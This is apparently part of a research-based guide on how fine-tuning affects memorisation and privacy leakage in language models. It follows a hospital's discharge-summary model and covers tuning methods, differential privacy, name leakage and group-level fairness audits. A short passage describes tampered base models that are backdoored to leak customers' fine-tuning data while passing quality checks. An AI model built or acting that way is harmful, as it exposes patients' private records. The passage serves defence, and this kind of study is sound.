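Fine-tuning has led models to reproduce hundreds of consecutive words from novels, even though novels are also hard to guess. A popular novel may appear many times in a pretraining corpus, and each word the model gets right provides context for the next. A random identifier may have appeared only once, and a name may be the only prompt available for it. These differences probably explain why results for books do not apply to identifiers, but no experiment has compared the two in the same model.

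### Predicting the direction for a planned run

An extraction test on the starting model shows how far leakage could rise or fall, but not how much of the memorised text will survive fine-tuning. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on a skill, then fine-tuned them on another task. Performance on the skill just before this fine-tuning did not reliably predict how much of the skill remained afterwards. They studied skills rather than memorised text, but the same could be true of extraction.

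The hospital's case falls between the well-studied ones. If the hospital starts from an aligned model, fine-tuning could bring back memorized text that alignment had suppressed. But writing discharge summaries is unlike continuing a web page, so this training should restore less recitation than the training researchers gave GPT-3.5. The most plausible result is a small change from a low starting level of leakage, but no experiment described here tested this.

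| Starting model and fine-tuning | Expected change in leakage of earlier data | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model, trained to continue text or write long literary passages | Rise from the aligned model, usually to below the base model | Strong for the rise, with several studies and model families; moderate for the comparison with base models |
| Base model, trained on new code | Large fall in verbatim text | **One study**, of StarCoder2; research on forgetting agrees |
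| Base model, trained to continue books | Little change | **One study**, of Llama 3.1 70B |
| Base model, rewarded for text that resembles its training data | Rise | **One study**, of six OPT models |
| Model that has partly forgotten regular details, trained briefly on the same kind of question | Rise | Moderate: two studies, mostly of small models that researchers had taught the details; one matched checkpoint |
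| The same, but with arbitrary strings and the model's own answers | Little or no change | **One study**, by Li and colleagues |
| Model with good recall of recently taught facts, trained thoroughly on new facts | Large fall in recall | **One study**, by Chen and colleagues; the facts did not come from pretraining |
| Any model, with generic web text mixed into the fine-tuning data | Less general forgetting; effect on extraction unknown | No direct test of extraction |
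| Aligned model, trained on a narrow task such as discharge summaries | Uncertain, possibly a small change | No direct test |

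## Leakage of the fine-tuning data and training methods that limit it

The hospital's own notes are usually more exposed than web text, so an audit has to test both datasets and report the results separately. Suppose the original model reproduces 50 of 1,000 web passages, and the fine-tuned model reproduces 20 of those passages plus 30 of 1,000 patient notes. The combined count would be 50 for both models, which would hide a leak that harms a new group of people.

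Leaks of fine-tuning data and leaks of pretraining data also have different remedies. The hospital can remove names from its notes, train on them fewer times or choose another tuning method, but it cannot change what the developer put in the pretraining corpus. Marek and colleagues define separate audits for the two datasets and another for records that may be in both.

### Full fine-tuning, head-only tuning and LoRA

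An early comparison suggested that training fewer weights could make leakage worse. In *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods*, Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and ran a membership test that could wrongly flag at most 10% of non-members. The test identified 81.6% of the training records after head-only tuning, 19.2% after full fine-tuning, and 15% to 17% after tuning with adapters, which are small modules inserted into an otherwise frozen model. The researchers suspected that head-only tuning leaked so much because it trains many weights (39 million) right next to the output.

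Later studies did not reproduce this ranking. Hou and colleagues trained models with each method for five passes over a set of Wikipedia text and measured how well the raw loss separated members from non-members. For Llama 2 7B, the AUC was above 0.999 after full fine-tuning, 0.889 after head-only tuning and 0.787 after LoRA. The order was the same for the smallest GPT-2, at 0.601, 0.536 and 0.483. The results may differ partly because the studies stopped training at different points. Mireshghallah and colleagues compared models that predicted unseen text about equally well, and head-only tuning was the slowest to learn, so it probably needed more training to reach that level.

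Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, looked for copied text instead. They fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 on scientific papers, had each model write 1,000 samples without a prompt, and ran the samples through the kind of plagiarism detector that Zeng and colleagues had used. After full fine-tuning on papers that each appeared 20 times, the detector flagged more than half of the smallest model's samples as paraphrases. After LoRA or head-only tuning it flagged almost none, whatever the model size or the number of repetitions. (Their version of head-only tuning also trained the last two layers.)

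Membership tests also show that LoRA leaks less than full fine-tuning, but they do not show that it leaks almost nothing. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the same news articles with both methods and kept the version of each model that best predicted unseen articles. The table shows the share of the fine-tuning articles that their test identified at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
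|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA's advantage shrinks as the model grows, so results from GPT-2 are a poor guide to the models a hospital would use today. Leakage also depends on the data. On a different news dataset, the same test identified 46.7% of members after LoRA training of Llama 2. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 membership attacks on its own LoRA models, which were trained cautiously to avoid overfitting. The highest AUC for Llama 2 was 0.775, on medical exam questions. Using the original model as a reference consistently strengthened the attacks.

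Extraction tests that start from part of a record also find a large gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA. In *Forget to Flourish*, Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 the first fifth of 500 news summaries from its fine-tuning data. It completed 93 after full fine-tuning and 6 after LoRA. But training choices can weaken LoRA's protection. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports substantial memorisation after 20 passes with LoRA. Joining several examples into one long training sequence had greatly reduced this memorisation. LoRA is a sensible default, but the hospital should test the LoRA model it has trained.

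### Training a prompt instead of the weights

Prompt tuning trains a few input vectors instead of the model's weights. Two close variants are P-tuning, which generates the vectors with a small extra network, and prefix tuning, which adds trained vectors inside every attention layer, where the model combines information from different words. Hou and colleagues compared these methods with LoRA and head-only tuning on Llama 2 7B. They measured quality by perplexity on unseen text, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better.

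| Method | Wikipedia text: AUC | Perplexity | Turning facts into sentences: AUC | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-only | 0.889 | 9.03 | 0.905 | 1.54 |
| LoRA | 0.787 | 8.27 | 0.852 | 1.52 |
| Prefix tuning | 0.484 | 11.04 | 0.621 | 1.98 |
| Prompt tuning | 0.478 | 7.96 | 0.582 | 1.72 |
| P-tuning | 0.487 | 7.59 | 0.626 | 1.64 |

On Wikipedia text, prompt tuning and P-tuning matched or beat LoRA's perplexity, and the membership attack did no better than chance against them. Both methods leaked more on the second task, in which the same kind of input always leads to a similar sentence. The attack's low scores are plausible because these methods train so few parameters. The prompt-tuning run adjusted only eight vectors, or about 33,000 numbers, which leaves little room to store thousands of records.

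A larger prompt can leak heavily. Marek and colleagues used a form of prefix tuning that trained 130 million parameters for a model with a billion parameters, and an attack that used the original model as its reference reached AUCs of 0.92 to 0.97. The LoRA setup in the same study trained only about a million parameters. The number of trained parameters probably predicts the risk better than the name of the method, although it cannot explain why head-only tuning leaked more than full fine-tuning in 2022.

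### Tasks that need the details

The task also affects how much of the fine-tuning data a model repeats. In 2023, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned T5-base on five tasks. The share of cases that their plagiarism detector flagged rose by 8.4 percentage points for news summarisation, 6.7 for medical dialogue, and less than 0.1 for sentiment classification and reading comprehension. It stayed at zero for translation. They then trained the model on one set of clothing reviews, either to summarise each review or to classify its sentiment, and the summariser again memorised more. They attribute this to a summary depending on many details of the input, while a classifier can ignore most of them.

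Writing discharge summaries is one of the high-leakage tasks, but the tuning method can offset this. When Wang and Li trained GPT-2 on the same medical conversations, full fine-tuning made its output much more similar to the training data. With LoRA, no sample reached their threshold for close similarity.

### Names that appear only in the input

Fine-tuning can make a model more likely to produce patients' names even if it is never trained to write them, because it reads the names while learning to predict other text. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, using 26,306 German clinical reports from a Munich university hospital. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B with a memory-saving form of LoRA to write a follow-up plan from the rest of each report. Names appeared in the input but not in the plans.

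After fine-tuning, the model assigned clearly higher probabilities to the names. Fine-tuning made it repeat a few names more often but did not make it reveal a larger number of different names. Given the 50 tokens before a name and the name's first letter, the original model produced the right name 25 times, covering 15 different names. The fine-tuned model did so about 46 times on average over several training runs, but covered only 14 different names.

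Szep and colleagues also counted outputs that matched any name in the dataset. The original model produced 9,638 matches, and the fine-tuned model averaged 9,835. Most are presumably common German names. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the number of correct names fell from 83 to 48 after fine-tuning.

A name's frequency in the reports explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model output it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the researchers trained it with steps about ten times larger. Deleting the most repeated names would therefore not reliably prevent leakage.

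### How differentially private training works

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can change the finished model. The usual method for neural networks modifies ordinary training in four steps:

1. Draw a random batch of records and compute a separate gradient g for each one.
2. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖). With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
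3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise in proportion to C, and update the weights with the result.
4. Record how much privacy the step has used, and stop training before the total exceeds a budget chosen in advance.

Clipping ensures that even a very unusual record can shift the sum by at most C, and the noise then hides a shift of that size. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, M the training procedure and S any set of possible outcomes. As Marek and colleagues state it, the guarantee is

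Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The second parameter, δ, allows for a small chance that the main limit fails, and Szep and colleagues set it to one in 100,000.

With ε = 1, adding a record can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. A membership test with a 1% false-positive rate can therefore find at most about 2.7% of members. With ε = 8, the factor is 2,981, which puts almost no limit on that test. Even at a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, the guarantee allows the test to find up to 30% of members. A model trained with ε = 8 may still leak much less than that, but only because the noise happens to be enough to stop the attacks people have tried.

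The differential privacy guarantee normally covers one record, not one person. If a patient has five notes in the dataset, ε = 1 for each note becomes ε = 5 for the patient, and the factor e^ε rises from 2.7 to 148. A hospital can avoid this by treating all of a patient's notes as a single record when it clips the gradients.

Differential privacy's limit on leakage still applies if an outsider prompts the model in a new way or fine-tunes it again, as long as the outsider doesn't train on the protected records. Unlearning offers no such assurance, since further training has often brought back text that unlearning had suppressed.

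### Four ways to protect the names

Szep and colleagues compared differential privacy with three methods that target names directly:

- Unlearning trains the finished model towards a version of its own predictions in which the names are less probable.
- Regularisation does the same during fine-tuning, alternating with the ordinary training.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows the finished model pairs of texts and trains it to prefer the one with the names masked.

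The tests used the clinical reports and also synthetic financial documents, which the model had to classify. The score for follow-up plans measures how similar they are in meaning to the real plan. The clinical figures are averages over several runs, while the financial figures come from single runs, with ε = 6 for differential privacy.

| Training | Score for follow-up plans | Correct names, given the first letter | Accuracy on financial documents | Correct names, no letter given |
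|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.719 | 45.6 | 87.2% | 3,601 |
| Differential privacy | 0.701 | 27.3 | 74.8% | 3,563 |
| Unlearning | 0.700 | 29.0 | 76.2% | 2,717 |
| DPO | 0.721 | 31.0 | 79.2% | 2,616 |

On the clinical reports, differential privacy kept about 90% of the score gain from fine-tuning. On the financial documents, it lowered accuracy by 12 points and barely reduced the number of names the model produced. The original model had produced 3,402 names before it saw any of these documents, so most of that count comes from guessing, which privacy training cannot prevent. Differential privacy reduced performance most on a third dataset of only 2,553 pathology reports, where the score for extracting information fell from 0.86 to 0.55. With fewer records to average over, the noise that differential privacy adds is larger relative to what the model can learn.

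Regularisation went badly wrong on the clinical reports. In a single run, the model produced 6,841 correct names, compared with 91 after ordinary fine-tuning.

The paper's summary favours the methods applied after fine-tuning as more consistent, but differential privacy was the most stable across its repeated runs. The ranking also changed with model size. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, DPO cut correct names from 48 to 3 and lowered the score from 0.739 to 0.701, while the model still produced 50 correct names with differential privacy. DPO may only have taught the model to withhold names, in which case someone with the weights could train it to produce them again.

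### No promise about the pretraining corpus

Differentially private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning records. The inequality compares two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on datasets that differ in one of the hospital's notes, so both start with any web text the pretrained model memorized. However low the hospital sets ε, the model it releases could still output a stranger's phone number from that text.

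Private fine-tuning could raise or lower leakage of the pretraining corpus. Marek and colleagues measured this on Pythia 1B by counting the samples from its pretraining data that the fine-tuned model still reproduced word for word. With full fine-tuning, head-only tuning and LoRA, the count mostly stayed above 460 whatever the value of ε. With prefix tuning and ε = 0.1, it fell only slightly, to about 430. Pythia is a base model, so the experiment doesn't show whether private fine-tuning would stop an aligned model from reproducing pretraining text that alignment had suppressed.

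### When the two datasets overlap

Some records may be in both the pretraining and fine-tuning data. For example, a published case report could be on the web and in the hospital's files. Private fine-tuning limits what the model reveals about the hospital's copy, but the model may still output the text because it learned it from the web. An audit should look for such records first, test them on the model before fine-tuning, and report them as a separate group.

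Marek and colleagues also asked whether overlap makes it easier to tell that a record was in the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned Pythia 1B on books from its pretraining corpus, on unseen books from the same source, and on material unlike the corpus. Their strongest attack used a reference model trained in the same way on another part of the fine-tuning data. The table shows its AUC, averaged over four tuning methods.

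| Fine-tuning data | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books from the pretraining corpus | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Unseen books from the same source | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Chat conversations | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| German Wikipedia | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Whether the books had appeared in the pretraining data made almost no difference to their scores. The evidence is weaker for the researchers' conclusion that the risk rises as the fine-tuning data becomes more similar to the pretraining data. At ε = 8, the chat conversations leaked as much as the books, and only German Wikipedia leaked clearly less. A less powerful attack, which used the original Pythia as its reference, averaged 0.55 on data similar to the pretraining corpus and 0.51 on the rest.

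The results at ε = 0.1 are also higher than the privacy guarantee should allow. If members and non-members come at random from the same data and δ is negligible, the guarantee limits the expected AUC to e^0.1 / (1 + e^0.1), or about 0.525. The averages in the table are around 0.6, and full fine-tuning on GitHub code reached 0.80. Either something besides the target model's memorization contributed, or the training did not meet the stated guarantee. The reference model is one possible cause, because if it had trained on the test's non-members, the attack would partly have detected the reference model's training data. The attack that used the original Pythia stayed within the limit, between 0.50 and 0.52.

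The researchers recommend an ε below 0.1 for sensitive data. The theory supports a value well below 8, but it is doubtful that these measurements justify insisting on 0.1.

### Tampered base models

A base model from an untrusted source may have been altered to leak the data its customers fine-tune it on. Rashid and colleagues showed that tampering with Llama 2 before fine-tuning raised the number of news summaries they could extract afterwards from 93 to 177 out of 500. In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) recovered up to 76.3% of a customer's 5,000 training questions word for word by prompting the fine-tuned model. The tampered models did as well as normal ones on general tests, so a quality check would not expose them. The hospital should download models only from the developer's official page and verify the files. It should also compute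 the loss only on the answers, because Zhang and colleagues traced the leak to training on the questions as well as the answers.

### What each measure costs

Changing the tuning method reduces accuracy the least, so it is a reasonable first step. Differential privacy reduces accuracy more, by an amount that depends heavily on the size of the dataset, but it is the only measure here with a mathematical guarantee. The loss of accuracy can also be larger for some groups of patients than the average. None of these measures reliably reduces leakage of the pretraining corpus. If the hospital publishes LoRA matrices or a trained prompt as a separate file, anyone can leave that file out and query the original model.

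| Measure | Cost in accuracy | Leakage of fine-tuning data | Leakage of pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | Small; perplexity of 17.0 instead of 16.0 on news, and no loss on Wikipedia text with personal details (Rashid and colleagues) | Usually much lower | No consistent effect |
| Prompt tuning or P-tuning instead of LoRA | None on two datasets; perplexity 8% to 13% higher on a third (Hou and colleagues) | Near chance on two datasets, higher on the third | No direct test; original weights unchanged |
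| Dropout (randomly switching off parts of the model during training), or leaving some layers untrained | Little (Ran and colleagues) | Lower in membership tests | No test |
| Differential privacy | From 0.02 on follow-up plans to 0.31 on a small set of pathology reports (Szep and colleagues) | Lower in most tests, with a guaranteed limit | No guarantee; little change in one study |
| DPO against names | None on follow-up plans for the small model; 8 points on financial documents (Szep and colleagues) | Fewer names; further training might restore them | No test |
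| Unlearning of names | 0.02 on follow-up plans; 11 points on financial documents (Szep and colleagues) | Mixed | No test |

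## Checking accuracy and leakage group by group

Suppose a fine-tuned model leaks 0.1% of 9,000 records written in one language and 4% of 1,000 records written in another. That makes 9 leaks in the first group and 40 in the second, or 49 in 10,000 records. The pooled rate of 0.49% is about five times the first group's rate and about an eighth of the second's.

A stratified check calculates each rate separately for groups of people, defined for example by language, sex, age, ethnicity or a rare condition. The hospital should check accuracy this way as well as leakage, because a model could write good summaries for most patients and poor ones for a few. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends choosing the groups in advance and including combinations of these characteristics.

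In *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) studied attacks that use public facts about a person in the training data to infer a private fact. These attacks can do badly across a whole dataset but still succeed on a few vulnerable groups. The researchers also developed a way to find those groups, so an attacker could target them alone.

Each group needs its own negative control, a set of people who were not in the corpus, because some people's details are easier to guess. Suppose a model gives the correct email address for 6% of people with English names who were in the corpus and 5% of those who were not. For people with Vietnamese names, the rates are 4% and 1%. Memorisation can explain only 1 percentage point of the rate for English names and 3 points of the rate for Vietnamese names, even though the raw rate is higher for English names. To measure the effect of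 fine-tuning, the tester does this subtraction for each group before and after fine-tuning and compares the results.

### How many records each group needs

A small group can appear safe because the tester has checked too few of its records. If the true leakage rate is r, the chance of seeing no leaks in n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

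highest remaining rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 100 tests produce no leaks, the true leak rate could still be near 3%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a leak. Ten notes from one patient don't count as ten independent tests.

Splitting records by several attributes at once leaves few in each group. Four languages, two sexes and five age bands make 40 groups, so 10,000 records would give each group 250 on average. Finding no leaks in 250 records is still consistent with a leak rate of 1.2%. If the tester also tests for differences at the usual 5% significance level, 40 comparisons will produce two false alarms on average even when no group differs, so each comparison needs a stricter threshold.

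These limits apply to samples. If the hospital tests every training record from a group of 80 patients, it knows exactly how many leaked from that model with those prompts, but it still knows little about how much a model trained on next year's patients would leak.

### Fairness measures and when they conflict

For classification, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, use several standard measures, including these two:

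- Demographic parity compares how often the model gives a positive answer. The gap is Pr(Ŷ = 1 | group A) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | group B), where Ŷ is the model's answer.
- Equalised odds compares errors. It requires the same true-positive rate (TPR) and the same false-positive rate (FPR) in every group. One summary of the gap is ½ × (|TPR_A − TPR_B| + |FPR_A − FPR_B|).

Demographic parity and equalised odds conflict when groups differ in how often the correct answer is positive. Suppose 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones need a follow-up visit. A perfect model satisfies equalised odds but flags older patients three times as often, which is a demographic parity gap of 20 points. To flag 20% of each group, the model would have to miss a third of the older patients who need a visit and flag 11% of the younger patients who don't. The equalised-odds gap would rise from 0 to 0.22.

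Equalised odds suits this case better, because the hospital wants to find the patients who need a visit. *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* applied it to heart recordings, comparing both error rates by sex and across three age bands. Demographic parity makes more sense when the recorded "correct" answers are unfair, for example because doctors have underdiagnosed one group. A model that answers yes for everyone satisfies both measures, so neither is very informative unless accuracy is reported too.

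Generated text has no single positive answer to count. In *Prompt Fairness*, Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025) put the same question in the wording of different groups of users, then measured how much the answers varied within each group (subgroup sensitivity) and how much they differed between groups (cross-group consistency). A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, for example by always giving one group the same poor answer while giving other groups better ones. Discharge summaries should differ between patients, so the hospital also needs to compare the rates of omissions and factual errors across groups.

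### Whose records are easiest to detect

The most detailed evidence of unequal leakage comes from diagnostic models. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) used seven clinical datasets of images, heart recordings and health records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. They measured how well a membership test could distinguish models trained on a given record from models trained without it.

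The test's pooled success rate was close to chance, but the test was nearly perfect for some patients. In emergency-department data, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were overrepresented by 126% among the 1% of records that were easiest to detect, relative to their share of the dataset. Black patients were overrepresented by 31% and patients with cancer by 18%. The disparity for Medicaid patients was large, but each of their records still had only about a 2.3% chance of being in the most exposed 1%.

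The over-represented groups mostly contributed less than 20% of a dataset's records, but over-representation correlated only weakly to moderately with group size. The significance tests were based on records rather than patients, and the emergency-department patients had about two records each, so the results may be somewhat less certain than they appear.

Suleymanov and colleagues found the same pattern in tables of personal data, such as bank and criminal-justice records, where the smallest groups were the easiest to detect. Their proposed explanation assumes, for simplicity, that what the model learns about a group depends only on that group's records. Removing one of n records then removes about 1/n of that information, so a record in a group of 50 would leave a trace about 100 times as strong as one in a group of 5,000.

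Group size explains only part of the difference in leakage. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) used tabular data to study a method that explains a model's predictions by showing influential training records. When the method showed a single record, the likelihood of disclosure was 10% overall and 21% for Asian and Pacific Islander people, who made up 3% of the dataset. But it was 9% for Black people, who made up 10% of the dataset, and zero for people under 20, who made up 5%. The researchers suggest that the last two groups were safer because their incomes, which the model had to predict, were easier to infer from general patterns.

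A person's risk may depend more on how unusual their record is than on their demographic group. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained small classifiers on chest X-ray models and tested whether patients whose age, sex or race was easier to read from the model's representation were also easier to detect. On one dataset, all 72 associations were close enough to zero to count as no effect. Patients with many findings, rare findings or few similar patients in the data were more exposed, although the measured features together left most of the variation unexplained. A demographic group could therefore face higher risk because more of its members have unusual records.

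*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested a generative model that predicts sequences of medical codes. The researchers prompted it with a patient's age and a diagnosis or procedure that appeared only once in the training data, then checked whether it predicted a sensitive condition. The two most worrying cases involved dependence on sedatives, which strongly implies substance abuse, and a manic episode, which strongly implies mental illness. The model could therefore have inferred the condition without remembering the patient.

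The researchers suggest changing details such as the patient's age and treating a large drop in the prediction as a sign of memorisation. This test is useful but not conclusive, because the prediction may also drop if the model has learned that the condition is rarer at the new age.

### Differences between languages

Szep and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on synthetic financial documents in seven languages and repeated the training three times. They extracted names from English and Spanish documents significantly more often than from German, Italian and Swedish ones, typically by 2 to 4 percentage points. The model produced almost as many correct names in total before fine-tuning, so some of the difference may come from how easy the names are to guess.

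Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *The Model's Language Matters*, found a different ranking. They fine-tuned small models on medical sentences in four languages and prompted them with the first five words of training texts. The Italian model reproduced more than 8,000 distinct pieces of training text and the Spanish one more than 6,000, compared with about 1,200 for French and fewer than 1,000 for English. In membership tests on a second set of models, attacks were most accurate for English, at 59%, and no better than chance for French.

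The researchers attribute the differences to the structure of the languages, including how repetitive and predictable they are. But each language had its own pretrained model, so the differences could also come from how those models were built and trained. Szep and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using the same model for every language, and they found much smaller differences.

The language of the fine-tuning data may matter more than grammar. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* (2025) found the most leakage in English across three Llama and Qwen models, and suggests that fine-tuning on English personal data likely caused this. The ranking of languages also varied by type of detail. For example, job titles leaked more in Chinese than in English from Llama 3.1 8B.

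### Accuracy gaps after fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average loss, so large groups have the most influence on it. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) gives an example in which 90.3% of patients are non-Hispanic and 4.3% are Hispanic. Reducing the average loss for non-Hispanic patients by a given amount lowers the overall average about 21 times as much as the same reduction for Hispanic patients. LoRA has this problem too, because it changes which weights are trained but not the loss. One remedy adds a penalty for the maximum accuracy gap, the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy.

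Fine-tuning doesn't always widen the gaps between groups. *mFARM* (2025) compared clinical language models before and after LoRA. On an emergency triage task, BioLlama's accuracy rose from 0.492 to 0.738. BioMistral's fairness score rose from 0.474 to 0.720, and most other changes in fairness were small. The original models often gave the same answer to every question, which can look fair but is useless, so a stable fairness score with much better accuracy is an improvement.

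*On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025) tested training a separate model for each group and merging the resulting weight changes. In tests of DistilBERT, a small language model, on online comments, merging cut the demographic parity gap by 41% to 58% compared with full fine-tuning or LoRA, and lowered accuracy by about one point. Results with Llama 2 on another dataset were similar. The experiments measured fairness but not leakage, and a model trained only on a small group's records might memorise more of them.

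### Who loses accuracy to privacy noise

Differentially private training limits each record's influence and adds noise, which can hide patterns that only a few records support. In 2019 Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed that private training can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) reports that other early work found private training made an already unfair model more unfair. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) describes a later explanation that attributes the accuracy gap mainly to reusing settings chosen for ordinary training.

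Suleymanov and colleagues compared ordinary and private random forests, which combine many decision trees. They split people by whether they belonged to the advantaged group and whether their true outcome was favourable. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy without any fairness correction.

| Dataset | Disadvantaged, unfavourable | Advantaged, unfavourable | Disadvantaged, favourable | Advantaged, favourable |
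|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, by age | +4.1 | +1.6 | −39.7 | −35.0 |
| Reoffending, by race | +12.8 | +13.9 | −29.9 | −36.7 |
| Medical spending, by race | +2.3 | +5.2 | −25.4 | −33.1 |

The losses varied much more by outcome than by demographic group. Everyone in a column has the same true outcome, so the pattern means the private models predicted the unfavourable outcome more often for both groups. A check by race or age alone would have missed most of the losses. Fairness scores often improved after private training, but the researchers attribute this mainly to a general loss of accuracy, not to better results for any group.

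Private training brought membership tests close to chance for nearly every group in these three datasets. But with weaker privacy settings (ε of 3 or 5), the smaller favourable-outcome group in the reoffending data mostly lost that protection, and accuracy for that group still fell by up to 49 points.

There is little direct evidence for language models. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) covers social bias in a model's output, which is related to accuracy for each group of patients but not the same. In the clinical experiments of Szep and colleagues, private training hurt performance most on the smallest dataset. This suggests that it could also hurt small groups within a dataset more, but they did not report accuracy by patient group.

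### Giving a small group more weight

One way to improve accuracy for a small group is to repeat its records or give them more weight in training. Repetition is one of the most reliable causes of memorisation in language models, so this could also make the model more likely to leak those patients' data.

Suleymanov and colleagues found that reweighting often slightly reduced membership risk for small groups. Their simplified model helps explain this. Doubling a record's weight doubles its effect on the trained model, but if the weights of all the other records in the group also double, its share of the group's total effect stays the same. Reweighting may also help the trained model predict unseen members of the group, which would make the training records stand out less.

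This is weak reassurance for the hospital because the experiments used small classifiers that output only a decision, whereas a language model can learn the exact wording of a note it sees repeatedly. Collecting new records from the group is safer than repeating old ones because it adds information without training the model more times on the same text.

Reducing an accuracy gap does not necessarily change leakage. Askari and Golnari removed the information about age, sex and race that a simple linear model could extract from X-ray representations. With one of the underlying models, patients under 40 who had a disease had been misclassified as healthy 16.7 percentage points more often than those in the largest age group. Removing the information cut this gap to 5.4 points, but the AUC of the membership test barely changed, from 0.698 to 0.700.

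Training for fewer passes over the data greatly reduced leakage in another X-ray model. The membership AUC was 0.907 after 30 passes and 0.694 after 5, with the same overall diagnostic performance. The hospital could try fewer passes before it tries reweighting, but it would have to check that the model had also finished learning from the small groups.

### Leakage of pretraining data by group

No known study has measured whether fine-tuning changes leakage of pretraining data more for some groups than for others. The closest studies each lack part of this comparison. Luo and colleagues tested 32 languages but did not study fine-tuning. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li and colleagues studied recovery after fine-tuning but reported one rate for all the people they tested. The separate medical study by Li and colleagues measured how much memorised text survived fine-tuning but also did not break down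 the results by group.

Leakage could plausibly differ between groups. Borkar and colleagues found that later training text was more likely to make a model reveal an email address if the text contained similar names. Names vary with language and ethnicity, so fine-tuning on a hospital's notes could make a model reveal details it had learned from the web about people who share the patients' backgrounds.

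### Groups that nobody recorded

Hospital records often lack ethnicity or first language, and web pages in a pretraining corpus rarely state them. Leaving an attribute out of the data does not rule out unequal treatment, because models can infer some attributes from other information. The tester can still group records by features of the text, such as its language, its length or whether it mentions a rare diagnosis. The tester can also measure how much each record differs from its nearest neighbours, since Askari and Golnari found that isolated records were more exposed.

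Software can also search for groups in which a model performs badly. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes one such group, mainly men with a high body mass index. The model's accuracy in this group was 89%, but it found only about 10% of the positive cases, with a margin of error as large as that estimate. Groups found this way need a second test on new records, because a search through enough combinations will turn up some that look bad by chance.

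Guessing ethnicity from names is less reliable. Suppose the two groups in the opening example differ by ethnicity instead of language, and the guesses are wrong for 10% of each. The people labelled as the smaller group would include 900 of its real members and 900 people from the larger group, so the measured leakage rate would be 2.05% instead of 4%. The guesses would also create sensitive data about patients who never supplied it. Asking a sample of patients to volunteer their ethnicity avoids both problems, but the sample may be too small to rule out a low leakage rate.

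Knolle and colleagues recommend reporting risk for each person, or for each record if the data doesn't identify people. This requires no group labels and shows whether a few people face most of the risk. It won't show what those people have in common, and reading their records may not either. Doctors cannot tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray, for example, so an expert reviewing the images with the highest privacy risk could miss a racial disparity.

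## Auditing a fine-tuned model before deployment

Before testing its discharge-summary model, the hospital should record what went into the model, state who will have access, and decide on the test sets, controls and leakage limits. If it sets the limits only after seeing the results, it can easily pick ones that the model happens to meet. The hospital then tests the model before and after fine-tuning, breaks the results down by group, decides whether to deploy the model, and documents the decision. Any later change to the model calls for new tests.

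### Recording the data and the starting model

The record should identify the exact version of the model the hospital fine-tuned and where the hospital downloaded it. It should include a checksum of the model's files, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters them. It should also give the training settings and list each fine-tuning dataset, with the number of patients in it and whether the hospital removed names.

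At this stage the hospital may still be choosing between a model with a published corpus and one without. The second may write better summaries, but the tester can't look up which web pages it was trained on, which rules out some of the most informative tests. The record should be detailed enough for a colleague to obtain the same starting model and get nearly the same test results.

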